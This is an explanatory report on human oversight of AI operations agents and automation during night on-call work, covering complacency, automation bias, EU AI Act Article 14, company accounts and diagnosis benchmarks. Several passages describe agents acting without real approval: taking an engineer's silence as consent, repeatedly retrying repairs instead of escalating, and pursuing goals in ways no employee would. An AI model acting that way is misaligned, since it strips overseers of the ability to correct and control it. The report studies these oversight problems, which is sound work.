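# Human oversight and override of automated operations at night and under time pressure

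## What does a person on call at night oversee, and when is an override meaningful?

Human oversight of automated operations means watching the machines that run a service or a plant and stepping in when they go wrong. Automation does much of the routine work on web services, power grids, pipelines and ships, which run around the clock. People remain responsible for it at every hour, whether they are awake on shift watching it or asleep at home with a phone beside the bed. As a last resort, they can override the automation by rejecting, stopping, reversing or replacing what it does.

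### One incident, from alert to recovery

The following incident is invented, but its stages are typical. At 02:31 on a Tuesday, the checkout page of an online shop begins to fail for a few customers while nobody is watching. At 03:05 the share of failed payments crosses the threshold set in a monitoring rule, and the rule raises an alert, an automatic notice that a measurement has left its permitted range. Because the shop is losing orders, the alerting system also sends a page, an alert that calls a particular person and keeps ringing until that person responds. The page goes to the on-call engineer, who is off duty and asleep but must respond when paged. If she slept through it, the system would ring a backup colleague.

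She acknowledges the page at 03:08 and has her laptop open at 03:12. The shop has an incident, an unplanned fault or loss of service that needs a response. An AI operations agent, a system built on a language model that investigates incidents and may propose or carry out fixes, has been investigating since the alert. In its summary, the agent attributes the incident to a software release that went out at 02:40 and proposes a rollback, a return to the previous version. She can approve the rollback with a button below the summary. She opens the graph of failed payments and sees that the errors began nine minutes before the release, so she rejects the rollback. The failures all come from one data centre, where the main database had switched over to a standby copy at 02:30. At 03:19 she sends the shop's traffic to a second data centre, and by 03:25 payments go through again.

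The traffic shift is a mitigation, which is an action that limits or ends the harm of an incident, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Nobody yet knows why the standby copy could not cope. On-call engineers generally mitigate first and leave the cause until morning, because customers can't wait that long. The engineer on call watches the graphs for another half hour to confirm the recovery, leaves a note for the day team and goes back to bed.

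The person on call overrode the automation by rejecting the rollback, a decision based on comparing two times on a graph. Approving it would have taken a couple of seconds and seemed reasonable to anyone who had read only the summary.

### The on-call engineer and the control-room operator

A power grid or pipeline usually also has a control-room operator, who stays awake on shift to watch the running system. The shop's engineer and a grid operator are both worse at their jobs at 03:12 than they would be at noon. The engineer woke only a few minutes ago, while the operator may have been awake for fourteen hours.

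The engineer has sleep inertia, the impaired thinking and reaction that follow waking and fade over minutes to hours. It is worst right after the page, when the engineer must make a decision. The operator does not have sleep inertia, except after a nap, but is impaired by having been awake for a long time. Both may also be in the circadian low, the early morning hours when the body clock makes alertness lowest. An engineer paged at four o'clock has sleep inertia during this low.

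The operator and the engineer also differ in what they know. The operator has been on shift all evening and remembers which line is out for maintenance and which alarm has been going off for no reason since ten. The engineer starts without this context and first learns about the incident from her screen, which may now show a summary by an AI agent. However, the operator has also spent hours watching displays on which little happened, while the engineer was monitoring nothing before the page because her employer relied on an alert rule with a threshold to detect problems.

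Some jobs are hard to classify. On many merchant ships, the engine room is unstaffed at night and an alarm in the cabin wakes the duty engineer, who is effectively on call.

### What the automation does

Much of the automation these people oversee is old and simple. Autoscaling adds servers when load rises, failover switches to a standby machine when the main one stops responding, and restart scripts restart failed services. In a substation, a protection relay opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of detecting a fault. These systems follow fixed rules, so the same inputs produce the same action, and an engineer can read the rules in advance. They tend to go wrong in conditions their designers did not foresee. For example, a failover in the middle of the night might move an online shop onto a standby database that cannot handle the load.

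Decision aids, such as an alarm display that ranks likely causes or a forecast of tomorrow's demand, only advise, and the person still has to act by hand. AI operations agents can also advise, but an operator can give them the means to act as well. These agents choose their own steps in an investigation, so nobody can tell in advance what they will do, and they present a conclusion in fluent prose whether or not it is right.

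A more exact way to describe such systems comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wrote it as a guide to which functions to automate and how far, on the ground that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions:

- gathering information
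- analysing it
- deciding what to do
- acting

Gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out can each be fully manual, fully automatic or anything in between. The degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does. An autoscaler performs all four functions, but only for one narrow question. A demand forecast gathers and analyses information and leaves the rest to people. In the invented incident, the monitoring rule gathered the information, the agent analysed it and proposed an action, and the engineer decided.

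*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's current five levels of autonomy for AI in its own site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large software services running. The levels differ in who performs each part of the response to an incident.

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Carry out | Direct several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Machine | Person | Person | Person | Person |
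| L1, assisted | Machine | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Machine | Machine | Person | Machine | Person |
| L3, high | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| L4, full | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The first four columns closely match the four functions. The last column covers incidents that no single action will fix, where somebody has to try a mitigation, watch its effect and adjust the response. Monitoring is automatic even at L0, as it was in the shop, where a rule rather than a person detected the failed payments.

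The engineer's role changes most at L2 and L3. At L1 the machine offers a hypothesis, and she must still approve a course of action and carry it out herself. At L2 the machine prepares the action and waits for her approval. At L3 it acts alone in well-defined scenarios, and people often get only a notification. An L4 system manages the whole incident, including undoing a mitigation that made things worse.

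Google sets stricter requirements for each higher level. L1 requires little more than working tools that people use. L2 requires confidence that the system proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the step from L2 to L3 critical because the system then starts changing production without real-time human approval, and they want rigour to increase with the risk of unsupervised actions. L4 requires evidence that the system can handle multi-step incidents. A single agent can work at two levels at once. Google's AI Operator, for example, needs approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents.

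Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect a system to be at L2 either because a safety check has failed or for a short period while people learn to trust the safeguards. In the first case, the engineer is asked for approval when there is reason to doubt the system's proposal. In the second, most proposals will be right, so the engineer will get little practice in refusing them.

### Complacency and automation bias

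Automation complacency means checking automation less than its risk warrants, so that its failures go unseen. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) find that most definitions share three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than is optimal or than some norm requires, and performance suffers.

Researchers disagree about the last element. If complacency exists only when somebody has missed something, the outcome is part of the definition, which looks circular. The alternative is to compare how often a person checks with how often they should. That is cleaner, but it needs a standard for the right amount of checking, which few control rooms have. It also allows that looking away may be sensible. Merritt and colleagues note that shifting attention from a very reliable aid to one's manual tasks may be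 rational, even though it delays finding the aid's errors. The word "complacency" suggests laziness, which is often unfair to the person.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. An engineer at 03:15 has several such tasks, since she is reading logs, answering colleagues in a chat channel and drafting a notice for customers while the agent works in another window.

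Automation bias is the use of an automated cue in place of one's own search for information. It leads to two sorts of mistake. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong: had the shop's engineer approved the rollback, she would have made one. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no warning. If the shop had been charging customers twice, and its rules counted only failed payments, an operator watching a quiet screen might well have taken the quiet for health. (Merritt and colleagues use "omission" differently, for a failure to act on an accurate signal.)

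If an engineer sleeps through a problem because no page came, the omission error belongs to whoever chose the paging thresholds. Once she is awake, the error is hers if she examines only the services the agent has flagged and misses a problem elsewhere.

Complacency and automation bias overlap most in errors of omission. An operator who misses a stuck valve because no alarm sounded has checked too little, which is complacency, and has taken the silence as evidence that nothing was wrong, which is automation bias. In errors of commission, one can occur without the other. A person may read the agent's recommendation very carefully and still go wrong because they read nothing else. Parasuraman and Manzey observed that researchers had typically studied the two separately, and offered a single model for both. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism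 Forum, summarises their view as being that omission and commission errors share a root cause in how people allocate limited attention. If that is right, giving tired people fewer things to attend to will help more than telling them to be more sceptical.

### Conditions of a meaningful override

A reject button lets a person override an action, but the override is meaningful only if that person can notice the problem, understand it, judge it better than the machine did, and stop or replace the action before the harm is done. The same test applies to approvals, which protect against harm only if the person would have refused a bad proposal. The shop's engineer met every condition, but small changes to her night, all invented, are enough to make them fail one at a time.

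Suppose the agent asks the person on call to approve forty restarts in one batch. She has the skill, the authority and plenty of time, but the screen shows the batch as a single line, and nothing marks the one restart that would affect the main database. She doesn't notice it, and approves all forty restarts without having seen any of them individually.

On another night the screen shows the database restart in red. The database belongs to a different team and she has never worked on it. She has noticed the risk and is free to refuse, but she does not understand the system well enough to tell whether refusing is any safer, and the only explanation she has is the agent's.

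A person on call can understand a problem and know how to respond but lack the power to act. Suppose she approves a traffic shift that proceeds in four stages, and at the second stage she sees the receiving data centre begin to overload. She knows the shift should be halted, but her account only lets her approve changes, not halt one that has started, so she has to wake somebody whose account can.

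Of the conditions for a meaningful override, enough time is the most easily missing. If an agent goes ahead unless someone objects within two minutes, and it pages a sleeping engineer at 03:05, it will have taken her silence as approval by the time she opens her laptop at 03:12, and the log will still record that a human had the chance to object.

Judgement is the hardest condition to check, because an engineer who notices and understands a problem, and has the power and time to act, may still choose worse than the agent, particularly ten minutes after waking. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 950 are right. A reviewer spots 25 of the 50 wrong ones and finds a correct replacement for 20 of those. She also rejects 5 per cent of the right proposals, about 48, and replaces them with something worse. As a result, about 28 fewer decisions are right than if she had accepted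 every proposal.

More generally, let *p* be the share of proposals that are right, *h* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer replaces with a right action, and *f* the share of right proposals that she replaces with a wrong one. Review increases the number of right actions only when

(1 − *p*) × *h* > *p* × *f*.

In the example *h* is 0.4, so *f* would have to stay below about 2 per cent. The limit on false rejections falls as agents get better. The reviewer can still improve results without being better than the agent overall, as long as she is right often enough when she disagrees with it. In the example, only 20 of her roughly 73 overrides helped.

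Counting decisions leaves out their consequences. If a mistaken rejection delays a repair by ten minutes and a mistaken approval wipes a database, 20 catches may far outweigh 48 delays. This is a reason to ask for human approval only where mistakes are irreversible.

The override needs all five conditions at once, so moderate reliability on each means poor reliability overall. If each held on nine nights in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold on about 59 per cent of nights (0.9 to the fifth power). In practice they are unlikely to be independent, because sleepiness makes a person worse at noticing, understanding and judging together. For the same averages, all five would then hold on more nights, but the failures would be concentrated on the nights when the person is most impaired.

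### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains its own list of what an overseer must be able to do. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets it out, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider either builds them in or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. The people who do the overseeing must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

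- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

Article 14 covers noticing a problem, understanding it and having the power to stop the system, but it doesn't cover time. It sets no minimum interval between a system's output and its effect, and it has no rule about whether the overseer is rested or has just woken up. The text doesn't explicitly mention night work, though "context of use" arguably covers it. The article treats good judgement mainly as awareness of bias. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a paradox, taken from the psychologists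 Mosier and Skitka: people trust accurate systems more, and the more they trust a system, the less likely they are to detect its failures. The post criticises Article 14 for neither acknowledging nor seriously addressing such problems. The article does acknowledge over-reliance by name, but the criticism that it doesn't seriously address the problem is stronger, because people can be aware of a bias and still be affected by it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, adds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that an awareness requirement is difficult to enforce. The deployer controls parts of that context, including shift length and the number of pages per night.

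Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which excludes most of the software that on-call engineers deal with. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That entry does not include ships. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, reports that the system must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and that its deployer must be an organisation that the authorities have designated as a "critical entity" under a separate directive.

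The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which rests on those draft guidelines, show how narrow the high-risk category is. An AI system that controls the fire alarms of a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but one that manages trouble tickets or predicts network load is not. In electricity, the Commission counts a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. It also excludes a system that warns the control centre of an impending outage so that the operator can switch loads. These distinctions are very fine, and a grid operator working at night could have trouble making them.

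An agent that rolls back releases for an online shop is therefore almost certainly outside Annex III. Agents that can do more dangerous things are harder to classify. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience where safety is not involved, but includes any component whose failure would endanger the health and safety of persons or property. An operations agent that could take down a network carrying emergency calls might qualify for that reason.

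As of December 2026, none of these oversight duties applies yet. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the Annex III obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The obligations for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I start on 2 August 2028. An older system, such as a high-risk anomaly detector that a private grid company puts into service before December 2027, comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

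## What do AI agents do on the night shift now, and what do they leave to people?

As of late 2026, AI operations agents at several large software companies start investigating an alert before anyone is awake. They read logs, compare graphs, look for recent releases and post a likely cause. People still approve most of the changes that could do serious damage. Nearly all first-hand accounts come from companies that sell these agents or the models inside them, and those companies publish speed figures much more readily than accuracy figures.

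### Google's chain from alert to repair

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe four systems that Google runs in its own operations. The account comes from the systems' maker, and neither it nor its figures are dated.

The first system, AI Alert, intercepts an alert before it reaches a person. It has about two minutes to work, because any delay to the mitigation is harmful. It queries monitoring systems, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies, then attaches its findings to the alert with links to the source data. It may suggest possible causes, but it cannot change the running service. An engineer who needs several minutes to get from bed to laptop would find the results waiting.

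Incident Hypothesis adds one likely cause and steps for checking it. In A/B tests, Google compared incidents handled with and without the tool and found that it cut the mean time to mitigate by 10 per cent.

Investigation Dashboards build a page of evidence for each incident, so that the engineer doesn't have to search dozens of standing dashboards. Product teams have written more than a hundred "troubleshooters" for them, small programs that run in parallel to check for known symptoms. Google credits the dashboards with a reduction of about 44 per cent in mean time to mitigate for supported incidents. This is hard to compare with the 10 per cent figure, because Papapanagiotou and colleagues mention an A/B test only for the latter, and the supported incidents are presumably the more familiar kinds, for which somebody has already written a check.

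With these three tools, the engineer still decides what to do. AI Operator, by contrast, receives the alert first. It runs several investigations at once, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents, and then selects a mitigation itself. Only critical operations need a person's approval, and a separate safety gateway limits what the agent does alone. After each attempt, the agent waits for a set period. It stops if the alert clears. Otherwise, it investigates again and looks for a different mitigation. When it cannot find the cause, or the situation falls outside its safe boundaries, it calls a person and hands over its record of the investigation.

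AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no success rate. They report that Google scores the agent every night against recent real incidents and counts a mitigation as correct only if it matches the right action exactly, down to the software version. A vague suggestion to "roll back" gets no credit. They also show one incident in which the agent got the cause wrong and failed to fix the problem.

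People still handle the critical approvals and the incidents that the agent fails to resolve. An engineer whose agent clears the minor incidents will get fewer pages, but a larger share of them will be hard.

### The Kiro team's alarm at 2:33 a.m.

The team that serves the models for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses Kiro's command-line version to triage its own alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), published on Kiro's own blog on 21 August, describes one investigation. At 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, an availability alarm fired because responses from one AI model were stalling midway. Monitoring opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent session for it. The agent had an index of 107 playbooks, each written for one kind of situation, and opened only those that matched.

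The diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. According to the diagnosis, streams were stalling silently, customers were affected, and the cause was either a production bug or capacity scaling. It also listed the other hypotheses as ruled out and recommended a next action. The on-call engineer then typed one sentence, which Somarouthu gives as "file the escalation" or "address the production bug". Somarouthu describes the engineer's real contribution as reading the brief, weighing its judgement call and deciding.

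Every claim on the ticket linked to the query behind it, so the engineer could open the link for "customers affected", see whether the numbers matched, and do the same for the two or three claims that mattered most. This would take minutes and would catch an invented or misread number. The agent set no deadline, so the only time pressure came from the customers whose responses were stalling.

The agent can rule out only the explanations it has generated. To find one it missed, the engineer would have to start a separate investigation across log groups, accounts and query languages, which is the work the agent is meant to save. So the engineer could confirm that the evidence was real but largely had to trust that it was complete. The brief also presented the decision as a choice between two causes, and someone who has just woken up is unlikely to think of a third. The arrangement invites automation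 bias, because it saves time only if the engineer does not repeat the agent's search.

Somarouthu argues, though, that without the agent, a human investigation would not yet have started at that hour. In another case from the same team, a week earlier, the agent did work that few people would do on a weekend night in the middle of an incident. An alarm had looked like a shortage of capacity across a whole model. The agent matched every error to the record of where the request had gone, and found that 96.5 per cent of the errors came from two serving cells, which are isolated groups of servers.

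Somarouthu also reports that 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls only read data. Reading is safe and reversible, so the team can let the agent do it unattended and put controls on the rest. However, the percentage is a poor measure of risk, because one write can do more harm than thousands of reads, and a wrong conclusion from reads can still lead a person to make a harmful change.

When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction as a lesson and feeds it into every later session. The team reports that at one point the system accepted whatever text was pending, so interrupted sessions saved raw ticket comments as lessons. The team fixed this by checking the format of each lesson and pruning the collection every night. A bad lesson can influence many later investigations, and it is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis because the engineer reading a brief at 2:46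 a.m. has little reason to suspect the notes behind it.

### Two accounts from Anthropic

In the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes using the company's Claude models to keep Claude running. His answer to whether Claude can fix its own incidents is "It's a no," and he points out that his team would need fewer people if a language model could be on call. His account deserves more weight than a vendor's success story because he is telling an audience that his employer's product can't do the job.

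Palcuie rates the models very highly at gathering evidence, which is one part of the work. On New Year's Eve, server errors were rising on Claude Opus 4.5, and he asked Claude to investigate. Claude traced the errors to an unhandled exception in the image-processing code, then noticed that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, out of roughly 4,000 created in the same way, most of which had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that the errors were a side effect of fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug for another team and not paged the account-abuse staff that night.

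Palcuie's counterexample is a cache failure. Claude's servers save intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word. When that cache fails, the servers must redo a lot of work, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling as errors appear. Each time, Claude mistook this for a rise in demand and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Written instructions fixed this case, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations, and he thinks a new colleague would immediately believe the wrong answer.

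Palcuie gave the talk in March 2026, so newer models may do better on his example. His team in London also hands over to the American West Coast at 6 p.m., and he doesn't have to be up before 6 a.m., so he doesn't work the worst hours of the night.

Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an undated article from 2026 that also promotes a set-up kit, is much more optimistic, but the job it describes is different and more forgiving. Claude is the first responder to failures in the system that tests and releases the company's code. Half of its first analyses appear within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and the quickest identify the root cause in four minutes or less. In the opening example, a colleague reported at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests were not running. Claude found the setting responsible and judged it safe to reverse. A person reversed it, and Claude confirmed the recovery three minutes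 later.

The fix is usually a pull request, a proposed code change that a person must review, merge and deploy. A separate agent, which works with its creator's permissions, can increase or reduce traffic to a new feature by itself. The author admits that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time.

Claude also triages alerts, which matters more for the night shift. It uses written criteria to decide whether each alert needs a page or can wait until morning, so the risk of an omission error now depends on the agent's judgement instead of a fixed threshold. Engineers can reject a bad proposal when they see it, but they can't override a decision not to page them while they are asleep.

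Other companies describe similar divisions of work. An engineer at LaunchDarkly used Cursor, another company's coding product, to build three agents. One investigates an alert and writes a plan, another reviews the plan, and if it passes, the result is a pull request that tags the on-call engineer. Vendors make bolder claims. AWS reports that preview customers of its DevOps Agent resolved incidents in up to 75 per cent less time, a figure that describes the best customer, not the typical one. On 2 December 2026, NeuBird launched an agent that acts as incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgement, according to *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), an article based on an interview with NeuBird's president.

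### What engineers want, and what one team got

Microsoft developers wanted much the same division of work before most of these systems existed. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed a July 2025 survey of 860 of them. On infrastructure and operations, 101 people gave substantive written answers about where they did and did not want AI. The most common wish, at 40.6 per cent, was for help in the first phase of an incident with working out which services are affected, what changed recently, and whether anything similar has happened before. They wanted AI to assemble the evidence so that they could concentrate on judgement.

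The developers did not want AI to change production without human oversight, including through autonomous rollbacks. "It does not get any permissions to do anything but read and alert," one wrote. Some feared that approval steps would become a formality. Google's AI Operator already acts alone on minor incidents, which these developers would not accept.

The sample is small and comes from one company, and only about 15 per cent of those invited to the survey responded. The answers also predate the current models by more than a year. Choudhuri and colleagues doubt that better models would change the answers much, because developers wanted to limit AI's role even in tasks they thought it could plausibly do. They attribute this to accountability and professional identity. That may be right, but people who have never worked with a reliable agent can't easily predict how they would feel about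 one.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) of AWS tested the kind of help that those developers asked for. The conference paper appeared on a public archive in November 2026. Eight engineers on a weekly on-call rotation used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, for 17 weeks on 232 tickets. The agent read each new ticket, searched the team's runbooks (written instructions for handling known faults), and posted an assessment, typically within 36 seconds. In the second phase, it also compared its assessment with what the engineers had done and suggested improvements to the runbooks.

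The engineers liked it, but the measurements are inconclusive. D'Antonio and Xie report that resolution times trended downward, though their weekly figures show this only for part of the first phase. Tickets from automatic alarms took an average of about 4.2 days to resolve in the first phase and 4.7 days in the second. There was no comparison group, and we can learn little about the first fifteen minutes after a page from tickets that stay open for days.

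The written observations are more useful. When a fault was entirely new, the agent offered little beyond generic advice. In one incident, caused by a rogue internal library, it retrieved a loosely related runbook that didn't help, and the engineer solved the problem by intuition. It once recommended checking a log file that did not exist, and a reviewer caught the mistake. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because this can reinforce a bad solution. The Kiro team had a similar problem with its lessons. The engineers made almost no updates to the runbooks in the two busiest weeks of the second phase, when the team most needed human review.

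### How often the diagnosis is right

The best recent figures come from benchmarks, where researchers already know the cause of each fault. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on 90 cases from eight public datasets. Most of the faults were injected deliberately. Each model received the measurements and logs from an incident and had to rank the components most likely to be at fault. A random guess would be right 5.5 per cent of the time.

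The researchers ran each model in up to three simple set-ups. In the first, the model got a prepared package of evidence and answered in a single call. In the second, it wrote its own database queries. In the third, it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and wrote its own analysis programs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the first answer was correct.

| Model | Single call | Own queries | Codex |
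|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0 | 71.1 | not run |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6 | 78.9 | 85.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8 | 64.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4 | 84.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2 | not run | 86.7 |

The best models are quick and name the faulty component first in about 87 per cent of cases. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 85.6 per cent using its own queries and took 45 seconds per case. Agents from earlier research, whose designers had fixed parts of the investigation in advance, averaged only 16 to 53 per cent on three mid-priced models. Bi and colleagues show why with an online shop whose inventory service had stopped receiving requests. The service produced no errors, but its request count fell to zero, and the shopping cart's logs recorded refused connections to it. One of the older agents followed a procedure with no step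 for reading logs, and named the cart as the faulty component because the error rate had risen there.

Running the agent a second time is a poor check on a strong model. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, got about a third of the cases right in some of its three runs and wrong in others, so a repeat would often expose a doubtful answer. GPT-6.1 Sol was inconsistent in this way on only 7 or 8 per cent of cases. Most of its remaining errors must therefore have recurred in all three runs, and an engineer who asked again would usually get the same wrong answer.

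Real incidents are likely to be harder than these. The researchers told each model when the fault had occurred. They also screened out 194 of the 542 cases they examined, including cases with several faults at once, no visible evidence of the fault, or other trouble beforehand. Some of the excluded cases had faulty labels or missing data, but an engineer on call has to handle messy incidents too. On the other hand, the study left out some of the strongest models, such as Anthropic's Fable, because of cost.

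*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents on real software with 90 injected problems, and adds harmless disturbances such as a component that crashes and recovers by itself. One problem is a retry storm, in which requests time out, the system resends them all, and the overload continues long after the original trigger has gone. Agents correctly diagnosed between 38.1 and 72.6 per cent of the problems, depending on the agent and model, and successfully mitigated between 40.4 and 78.5 per cent, so at least one agent mitigated more problems than it correctly diagnosed. The disturbances lowered every agent's diagnostic score, and when several faults occurred together, the agents tended to find only some of them. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the absolute scores are probably too low for December 2026.

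A wrong diagnosis that sounds convincing may also mislead a person who has just woken up. *CloudIR-Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark that gave models only the text of incident reports, found that the models often made up plausible causes and left out critical technical details. In one example, the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model correctly wrote that file uploads were failing, but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue. An engineer would recognise the symptom and might therefore trust the diagnosis too.

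Suppose that an agent's proposals were right as often as the best of these diagnoses, 87 per cent of the time. A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of the wrong proposals would then do more good than harm as long as she spoils fewer than about 6 per cent of the right ones, by the inequality given earlier. That standard is hard to meet at three in the morning, though it is easier than the 2 per cent limit for an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time.

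### Who should respond first?

Boris Tane, who is building a company on the idea, thinks that agents should investigate alerts before anyone is woken. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, an essay of 21 August, Tane (2026) observes that many pages wake someone just to check the data and conclude that nothing is wrong, which until recently only a person could do. To avoid waking people too often, companies set their alert thresholds high and ignore weak signals, some of which turn into emergencies. An agent can investigate every small deviation, so problems would come to light earlier and people would sleep. In Tane's scheme, the agent closes false alarms, repairs what it can and pages an engineer only for novel problems, with the evidence already assembled. If the repair requires a code change, a person approves or rejects a pull request.

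The Kiro and Anthropic accounts show agents producing a useful first analysis in about fifteen minutes, and benchmarks suggest that the best models usually identify the failed component correctly. Agents should also be compared with a real engineer on the night shift, who is tired, working from partial information and sometimes wrong.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that agents will resolve many incidents, but he worries about the one they can't. To be first responders, agents need permission to act without a human, and he doubts that they will stop and call somebody when they can't handle a problem. He thinks they will more likely try a repair, make things worse and try again. Engineers would then face a fault that was already too complex for the agents and has been further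 complicated by several failed repairs. They would have to understand the software and the agents' behaviour together, and might have to work against agents that are still making changes. Hochstein adds that agents don't fail as colleagues do, citing a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable employee would.

Hochstein presents this as a prediction and names no outage that has followed this course, but the parts of it are plausible. After a failed mitigation, AI Operator normally investigates again and chooses another. Google requires it to escalate when it can't identify the cause, but that rule doesn't help when an agent confidently identifies the wrong cause. This happened in Palcuie's cache failure, where Claude had an explanation every time, so such a rule would never have applied.

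The disagreement therefore depends on whether an agent can recognise a novel fault, which the accuracy figures don't measure. An agent that is right 87 per cent of the time and pages someone for the other 13 would justify most of Tane's scheme, but if it acted on all its conclusions, it would sooner or later produce Hochstein's incident. Tane proposes a trial in which a team hands its noisiest alert to an agent for two weeks and counts how often the engineers concluded anything that the agent had not. This would sensibly test whether the agent can dismiss false alarms, but it would reveal very little about rare and complicated failures, which are unlikely to occur within two weeks on an alert that everybody already ignores.

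There is a strong case for letting agents investigate first, because an investigation that only reads data doesn't change the system and does little harm if it is wrong. Letting them act first is justified only for small, reversible repairs, with a limit on how many they may attempt before they must call somebody. Tane's pull requests are a partial safeguard, but they bring back the problem he set out to solve. If the service is down at 3 a.m. and the repair needs approval, either it waits until morning or the agent wakes an engineer to approve or reject a change she has never seen.

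## Why do people check automation less when it has been right before?

An engineer whose AI operations agent has diagnosed forty incidents correctly will probably check the forty-first diagnosis less closely than she checked the first. This is partly reasonable, because checking takes time that she could spend on the repair. Checking less becomes dangerous when the agent's record is a poor guide to the current incident, or when she still opens the graphs but no longer takes in what they show.

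### The 1993 experiment

Accident investigators were blaming crashes on poor monitoring of automation before anyone had measured the effect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The simulation had three tasks: keeping a drifting marker on its target, managing the fuel, and watching the engine gauges for malfunctions. In the main experiment, people did the first two by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

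The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed at either about 88 or about 56 per cent for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, people with the unchanging routine were doing much worse. They caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the changing routine caught about four-fifths. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a review of this research, reports that people who monitored the gauges without the routine, while still doing the other two tasks, caught over 70 per cent. An unchanging routine therefore left people worse at spotting malfunctions than having no routine.

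The group with unchanging reliability included people whose automated routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so a good record cannot be the whole explanation. Steady performance also mattered. Perhaps people decide how much attention a machine needs and then stop revising that decision unless its behaviour changes often enough to unsettle them. The level of reliability also has its own effect. In another experiment, which Merritt and colleagues describe, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

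Parasuraman and colleagues also ran the simulation with the gauges as the only task. People then caught the routine's failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference. They could evidently recognise a malfunction on the gauges, and trust in the routine was not enough to stop them looking. They looked away when they also had a manual task. People can see at once when a marker drifts off its target, so checking a gauge that the routine already monitors seems like something they can put off.

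An engineer handling an incident at 03:15 is in the multi-task condition. A control-room operator on a quiet night is closer to the single-task condition, but the reassuring results from that condition may not apply to a whole night, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and malfunctions were frequent. Gouraud and colleagues cite research showing that people cannot sustain attention for hours. They also describe a simulator study in which pilots with nothing to do thought more about unrelated matters when the level of automation was higher. An operator with no competing task may still lose track of the screen because their mind wanders, even before sleep loss has any effect.

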